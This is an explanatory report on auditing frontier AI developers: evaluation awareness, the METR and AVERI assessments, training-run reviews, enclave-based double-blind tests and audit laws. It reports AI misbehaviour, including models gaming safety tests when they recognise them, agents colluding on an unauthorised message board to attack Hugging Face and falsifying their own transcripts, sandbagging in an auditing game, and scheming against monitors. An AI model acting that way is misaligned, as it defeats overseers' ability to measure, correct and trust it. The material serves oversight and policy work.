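Other measurements track how often models recognise tests without being asked. Some count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic instead has an AI investigator look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, and counts a transcript when recognition seems to have affected the model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures from the company's November system card.

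| Model | What counted as recognition | Share of test samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | Voiced awareness of any test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | Voiced awareness of any test | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Voiced awareness of any test | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 32% |
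| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

The measures differ, so only rows of the same kind are comparable, but newer models score higher within each kind. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had also improved, going from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

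Counts of how often models say they are being tested probably understate the problem, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI warns that models' reasoning about grading and oversight may not stay readable, and considers it important to study this reasoning throughout training as well as in the finished model.

### What recognition does to the results

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. An auditor would then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need 2,995 tests, compared with 299 if the model recognised none of them. If the model recognised every test, the auditor would never see the misbehaviour, however many tests they ran.

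There is some evidence that one current model cheats less when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same extra line, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and its author calls it tentative, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

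*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI's own researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

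The two results may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Together, they mean an auditor can't correct for models recognising tests by assuming that models are always a little worse than they look. Apollo Research had made a similar point about an older model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less in test environments where it more often voiced awareness of being tested, but that within any one environment there was no consistent link between voicing awareness and deceiving.

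For the latest models, there is often too little published evidence to tell whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. cheema points out that Anthropic reported how often this recognition affected Mythos 5.2's choices, but gave little or no estimate of whether it made them better or worse. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced awareness of testing so often. OpenAI reports that Apollo, which had only three days with Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

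Mistaking a real system for a simulated one may be more dangerous than the reverse. In the simulated hacking contests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, which could make its attacks less alarming. But the UK institute noted that in some security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real system as simulated before exceeding their authority.

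### Volkswagen's emissions software

Human organisations also behave differently under inspection. Volkswagen, for example, used software that automatically cut its cars' pollution during emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel, and the software recognised the test from signs like these.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although it had passed in the laboratory. The company offered technical excuses for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesel models for the next year, it admitted using software to cheat the laboratory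 test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Regulators had repeated a precise laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars for years without suspecting anything. More laboratory tests would have given the same result, just as more tests of a model would if it could recognise them. Some of Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software, so investigators could question them and search their emails. A model that has learned to recognise tests is harder to investigate, because possibly nobody at the developer knows what it does differently during them.

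### Surprise visits, outside confirmation and field measurement

Auditors had remedies for this kind of deception, such as surprise visits, long before the Volkswagen case. For a model, the equivalent of a surprise visit is a test that looks like ordinary work, because the content of a test can reveal that it is a test. The date makes no difference, because a model does not prepare between visits.

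OpenAI tried this on a large scale with 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last request and had Astra respond, while another model simulated the computer's replies. A judge that compared each result with the original picked the simulation as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, which is far below the rates in Apollo's invented scenarios but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic.

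In these simulations, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer cases than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. These results are better evidence than an obviously artificial test could provide. But the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reveal less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

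Outside confirmation is a simpler remedy. To check a company's cash, an auditor writes directly to its bank instead of relying on the company's own figures. The same approach works for models whenever someone else holds a record. peralice found that Fable 5.2 described solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, a difference that changed what the solutions did. Anyone could confirm this by reading the code. Auditors can also check server logs to see whether a model ran the tests it reported running. No such record exists for a general tendency, such as favouring one country. Asking a second copy of the model adds little, because the copy has the same weights. Readings of the model's internal activity come closest to independent evidence, but the probe that correctly pointed to Cedar also reacted to double negatives.

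The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests for new cars. An AI developer can do something similar by monitoring real use, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Monitoring real use avoids the need to make a test realistic, but it can only begin once a model is in use, so the model may do harm before anyone measures it. Volkswagen's cars had been on American roads for about five years when the researchers tested them.

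Those researchers measured nitrogen oxides because the law set a limit on those emissions, and the result was obvious once the equipment was in the car, even though they had not set out to catch a cheat. With a chatbot that slightly favours Russia's interests, someone would first have to think of checking for that preference, and a monitor would then have to compare a great many policy answers to distinguish it from ordinary variation.

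## Two outside assessments of AI developers in 2026: METR and AVERI

Outsiders often need a developer's permission to examine its most capable AI models because the models run only on its own systems, whereas researchers could measure a Volkswagen on public roads without asking the company. In 2026 two non-profit organisations obtained unusual access. METR, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, examined internal models and private information at four frontier developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which opened in January to promote independent audits of AI developers, tested a Google model with questions that Google was not supposed to be able to read.

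### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave it private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

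METR assessed each company over a period, as a financial auditor does, whereas outside testers usually examine one model shortly before its release. It designed the assessment to be repeatable at intervals, regardless of model releases. This suits the risk METR was studying, which comes from AI agents (models that take actions on a computer) working inside the developer. A company can give these agents access to its code and servers before releasing them, and it may never release some of them. In July 2026, about 95% of the agents in a serious incident at OpenAI ran on a research model that the company did not intend as a product. A check tied to product releases would probably have missed that model.

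METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence under three headings: means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). The evidence came from METR's own tests of internal and public models, information from the companies, published documents, and an exercise at Anthropic in which testers acted as attackers.

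Financial auditors use a similar list, known as the fraud triangle, to judge how likely it is that someone has falsified the accounts or stolen from the company. Its parts are pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, which is the reasoning that lets a person feel justified. For example, a clerk might have gambling debts, sole control over the list of suppliers, and a belief that the company has underpaid its staff for years. An auditor can use these facts to decide where to test more, though they don't prove a theft.

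Opportunity means much the same in both lists, and motive corresponds to pressure. The fraud triangle leaves out means because almost any clerk can invent an invoice. An AI agent's abilities can change with every new model, so METR has to measure them each time. METR's conclusion also depended on those abilities, because the agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment robust. Such a conclusion becomes outdated as models improve, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

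METR's assessment has no heading for rationalisation, but investigators at OpenAI later found something like it. Agents recognised that an attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help other agents. A chain of thought is more direct evidence of this than the interviews and behaviour from which an auditor has to infer an employee's attitude, as long as it reflects what the model is doing.

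METR's finding is hard to turn into assurance because no outside standard specifies how difficult it should be to start a rogue deployment. One reader might take "plausibly" to mean a 10% chance and another 60%. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can learn little about whose monitoring is weakest.

### What the companies could withhold

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without any public notice before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company withdrew, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to do so. Employers in New York had a similar choice about whether to publish a bias audit.

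Companies could also remove or anonymise private information. METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of supporting details that METR did not flag in the report.

METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected the report. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It stands by its conclusions. Financial auditors also depend on clients they might offend, but a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to appoint another, whereas an AI developer that disliked METR's questions could have left the pilot.

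METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on the four companies seems to have appeared by early December. It has published narrower work on Anthropic. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of a report that the company wrote in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The terms varied a good deal:

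| Assessment | Evidence | The company's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Internal models and private information | Redact its own private information |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Included tests over ten business days of remote access | Review and edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
| Part of the risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Redact anything or veto publication |
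| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive private data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

Anthropic made no redactions in October. In November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

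In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's doubts but could not fully retrace the reasoning behind them. Financial auditors also keep their working papers confidential, but the PCAOB inspects those papers at the firms that audit listed US companies, and no regulator inspects METR's.

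### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems began communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on the incident in August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks. They took no payment from OpenAI.

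On 29 July the investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and worked from 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

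The return visits improved the sample. OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they might not have represented agents that did other things on the board. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board.

Wijk and colleagues then checked whether their transcripts were missing any relevant activity. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Auditors similarly use bank records to find unrecorded payments. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. The check could not find agents that communicated only in other places,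 but the investigators thought that a small minority of the relevant messages were sent there.

The records were also less reliable because some of the agents under investigation had altered them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained actions the agents had falsified. Every case the investigators noticed was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor would have the same problem after learning that clerks had been practising how to edit the ledger.

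No team could have read all the evidence in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, search and summarise the material. They checked its work by hand where they could, but did not catch some of its errors for some time. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on Sol. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using another developer's model would have reduced this conflict of interest, but OpenAI might not have wanted to show it the transcripts.

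The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. They could inspect records and ask staff questions, but they could not get stronger evidence by putting the model in a similar situation and seeing what it did. MINT's news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports Greenblatt's explanation that, as a result, nobody could check whether the model would have behaved the same way on equally long and impossible tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

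### The question the agreement excluded

The agreement with OpenAI did not allow the investigators to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how the company could correct it. They also could not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but not what in their training had made them likely to do it. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain part of what happened, but following it up was out of scope.

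OpenAI published an account of the training on the same day. According to MINT, the company found rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model, and wrote, "This behavior was subsequently reinforced." This may be the most useful published statement about the cause, but it relies on OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

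According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require enough access to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use automated tools to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also retrain the model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed.

### Assessing the training run

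Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research (2026) had proposed in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* that outsiders should routinely examine training. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want and hides its intentions or abilities. Testers can catch a scheming model if it misjudges when it can act unnoticed, or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A finished model might be careful and have reasoning that is hard to understand, but Apollo thinks the same model may be easier to catch partway through training.

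The first level of access covers checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developer can run the assessor's tests on them and return the transcripts, or let the assessor question them directly and adapt the tests. Apollo has done something similar with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model. MINT reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time. An assessor who tested only the late checkpoint would have missed this increase.

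At the second level, the assessor inspects the training data, including examples of good answers, practice tasks, the programs that score the model's attempts, and records of those attempts. This could show whether training rewarded a bad behaviour, which tests of a checkpoint cannot. It could also help identify the cause. A slight pressure towards cheating across hundreds of tasks is harder to fix than one faulty scoring program. Apollo Research worries that developers will have an incentive to decide that the cause is one that is easy to fix.

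The third level is a review of the developer's decisions. Suppose staff notice that a model has begun to reason about tricking its grader. They could fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before this began. Or they could add training examples in which the reasoning looks better, which might only teach the model to stop writing about the trick. Either choice might seem sensible at the time, but a developer that does the second often enough has, in effect, trained the model to pass its checks. Under Apollo's proposal, staff would log what they saw and did each time, and outsiders would read the log.

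Reviewing the log is a test of controls. Inspecting the data has no real counterpart in the payment audit, because auditors do not investigate how a clerk learned the job. Together, the three levels are the nearest equivalent to auditing the process that produced the model. The assessor would learn what pressures had acted on the model, but would still have to judge their likely effects.

### Objections to the proposal

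Developers guard their training methods closely, and Apollo accepts that assessors would see some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world. It separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as an idea for an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk information by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. To protect ideas, it has to rely mostly on a confidentiality agreement, because an assessor cannot forget them. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. An assessor could also send grading instructions for the developer to apply to its own data and receive only the scores, although writing good instructions would probably require seeing some of the data.

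A more basic difficulty is that nobody has yet seen a scheming model arise naturally, so even an assessor with complete access would not know for certain what to look for. Developers have little reason to admit outsiders who lack a proven method, and outsiders cannot develop one without access. Apollo proposes building up access and methods gradually, which seems reasonable but slow. The review of decisions also lacks a criterion, because nobody knows how many corrections of the second kind are too many. The developer's staff would write the log, so unless reviewers could compare it with the checkpoints and data, they would have to trust staff to record the less flattering decisions.

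Scheming might also be undetectable at every stage, or begin only after training. MINT lists a comment by Alex Mallen, who finds it somewhat more plausible that scheming begins while the model is in use than during training. The July incident is consistent with both possibilities. Agents drew others into the attack through messages they exchanged while working, but OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

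Anthropic already monitors its own training, but MINT quotes the company's admission that the process for one model "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it", and that it had not quantified how effective the process was. This seems a good reason to let someone else measure it. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it intends to carry out such assessments, but its argument about delay is strong. Testing a finished model can delay its release, whereas assessors can examine a training run while it is still going on.

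### A test with secret questions

Outside testers have confidential material too. If they send their questions to a developer's servers, the questions can end up in the training data for a later model, perhaps by accident, and that model's score will then be too high. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare this with a student who has seen the exam paper in advance. The developer could give the testers its weights instead, but it would risk a thief or competitor getting them.

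*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this, which AVERI, Google and several partners tried in the summer of 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google model, on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The questions were designed to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

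OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains the role of PySyft, the non-profit's software for joint work on private data. Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had tried PySyft in 2024, but with an old public model and a few rows of a public dataset, so neither side risked revealing confidential information.

### Secure hardware, attestation and approved code

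The test ran in an enclave, a protected environment on a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the company that owns the machine. It works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
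2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who inspected the memory from outside would see only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The signed list of these fingerprints is called an attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. It also sends a fresh random number, which the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
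5. If everything matches, the developer sends its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends its questions and any code of its own, all in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. It then releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive them.

Approval is simple when the code holds no secrets. For example, two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances could both read a short program that compares the balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. Approval is harder when a developer's code can reveal how its model works, or an evaluator's code can reveal how it marks the answers.

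Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code. A tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two sets of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot fully read, because the hidden parts cannot pass the evaluator's questions to the developer.

In AVERI's test, the enclave produced the answers and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. They never saw the weights.

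### Which model was tested

The attestation lets an evaluator confirm that the expected software is running, so a developer cannot swap in another program unnoticed. It does not by itself show that the weights belong to the model customers use. In the process Trask and colleagues describe, the fingerprints cover the software, and Google sends in the weights separately. They report no comparison between those weights and the ones behind Google's public service, so AVERI seems to have relied on Google's word that they matched.

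An enclave could provide better evidence by calculating a fingerprint of the weights during the test and signing it together with the results. If the public service also ran in an enclave, it could sign the fingerprint of its own weights, and a customer could check that the two matched. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype meant to let users verify that they are dealing with a compliant model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could confirm, without revealing the model's details, that a test ran on the relevant model.

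A matching fingerprint would rule out the switch of models that Godinot and colleagues analysed. But the company could still change the instructions, filters and tools around the weights, so each of these would need its own fingerprint.

### What the pilot left unverified

Trask and colleagues disclose several ways the pilot fell short of the full design. Rebuilding Flash-Lite entirely from open-source parts would have taken Google too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine it to the agreed list of operations. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because Google uses private signing keys to build it. In addition, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

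These gaps matter more because Google owned both the cloud and the model. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, which is reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the test. Here, AVERI was relying partly on Google not to look at its questions. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to make a deliberate effort to see them. This is still a useful improvement, because it makes accidental leaks much less likely.

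Keeping the questions secret does not stop a model from recognising a test by its content. AVERI's access was also black-box in practice, because AVERI saw only the model's answers. An enclave could in principle run approved code that reads the model's internal activity and returns only the readings. This would give evaluators some white-box evidence without showing them the weights.

Secrecy also makes the findings harder to use. OpenMined confirms that Google could see neither the questions nor the responses. A company that disagrees with a grade cannot check the answer, and it may struggle to fix a fault from only a general description. An evaluator could release a few of the failed questions, but could not safely reuse them.

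AVERI, which took no payment for the work, gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The public learned that the method could work, but was not told how Flash-Lite had answered.

Flash-Lite fitted on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues, citing tests by the chip maker NVIDIA, say the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. The slow part was for separate organisations to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code.

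## Mandatory and promised audits of AI developers

METR and AVERI could examine AI developers only because the companies agreed, and the companies set many of the terms. Lawmakers have begun to require outside audits. The closest precedent already in operation is Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Since 2023 it has required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, treats these audits as a forerunner of the first American law to require audits of frontier developers.

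### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

A platform's auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Digital Services Act, which range from handling complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections. The European Commission's rules require reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels that auditors offer. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

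The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

Much of the interest in these audits concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees. Platforms have to explain the main factors behind these choices, offer at least one version that does not rely on a profile of the user, and assess the risks the system creates. The first two duties suit ordinary audit methods. An auditor can compare the published explanation with the engineers' documents, then turn off personalisation on a test account and check that the feed changes.

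Accounting firms carried out many of the first audits, whose reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited Meta's and Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. The firms mostly questioned staff, inspected documents and settings, and walked through how features worked. They reached positive conclusions on many duties but negative ones on others, so several platforms received a negative overall opinion.

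The duty to assess and reduce risks was harder to audit. To test whether a video feed steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm, an auditor could set up accounts that pose as 14-year-olds and count the harmful videos each one receives, but the law does not define how many is too many. Brown found that each audit firm had to develop its own criteria, so two platforms with identical feeds could get different conclusions.

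A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to write a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit and its own report within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information. The Commission, not the auditor, decides whether the platform has broken the law, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

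### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

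Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

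Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these duties. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

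The Act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to run a model, and it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The redactions can protect trade secrets, security and public safety, and the developer must explain the nature of each one as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, so they may have to rely on the developer's judgement of what to leave out.

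A developer that fails to commission an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the risk of bad publicity may matter more.

### California, New York and Virginia

California and New York had already passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Advocates had wanted both laws to require audits too, but neither final version included that provision, according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* by the policy firm MultiState.

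California lawmakers have since moved to regulate AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two measures. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

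Illinois will require audits but has no register of auditors. California is preparing to register auditors, though its frontier law does not require anyone to hire them.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. It describes four layers of checks:

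1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

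The second and third layers resemble internal and external audit in an ordinary company. The accord creates no legal duty, and Trump described it to reporters as morally binding.

It originally had no dates either. After a meeting with the companies, the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
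|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | January 2027 |

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, made the commitments in its place. The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors but set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the standards for its controls. The auditor could usefully comment on the draft standards, but helping to write them would make it less independent when judging the results.

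Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so stricter qualifications might benefit the firm. The criticism is still fair, because under the accord a company could hire a consultant who had designed its controls the year before.

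The three schemes differ most in what happens after the auditor reports:

| | Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Platforms with 45 million monthly EU users | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Six signatories |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the Act | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework | Whether safety controls work |
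| Who sees the report | The public, with confidential parts removed | The public, with redactions | The board committee |
| Required response | Written plan within a month | None | Committee ensures repairs |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

### Keeping a policy and having a good one

A compliance audit can correctly find that a developer kept its policy, but that finding may matter less than readers suppose. For example, a developer's framework might state that it will test each new model on 200 simulated break-ins, with one attempt at each, and release it only if the model succeeds in fewer than 20%. If the latest model succeeded in 34, or 17%, and the company released it, an auditor who read the logs and repeated some of the tests would confirm that the company kept its policy.

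The policy itself may be inadequate, because real attackers can try more than once. If every attempt on every target had a 17% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed 1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 84% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some targets are much harder than others, but a limit based on single attempts could still be far too lenient. An auditor who only checks whether the company follows its framework has no reason to object to such a limit.

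The model might also be unsafe even under a good policy. It could have underperformed on purpose, as Cedar did in the UK institute's auditing game, in which case the 17% is wrong however carefully the company measured it. The auditor has to examine the model to find this out.

The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. The framework must describe thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company chooses them. Because the company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to 200 break-ins and a 20% limit is much easier to catch falling short than one that commits only to "appropriate testing". The company may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

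The audit could also extend to the evidence behind a developer's public statements. It covers the whole section of the Act, and the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, an auditor could argue that checking compliance means checking the evidence for that announcement. It is hard to predict how far auditors will go, since the developer hires them and the Act does not specify whether they must check such evidence.

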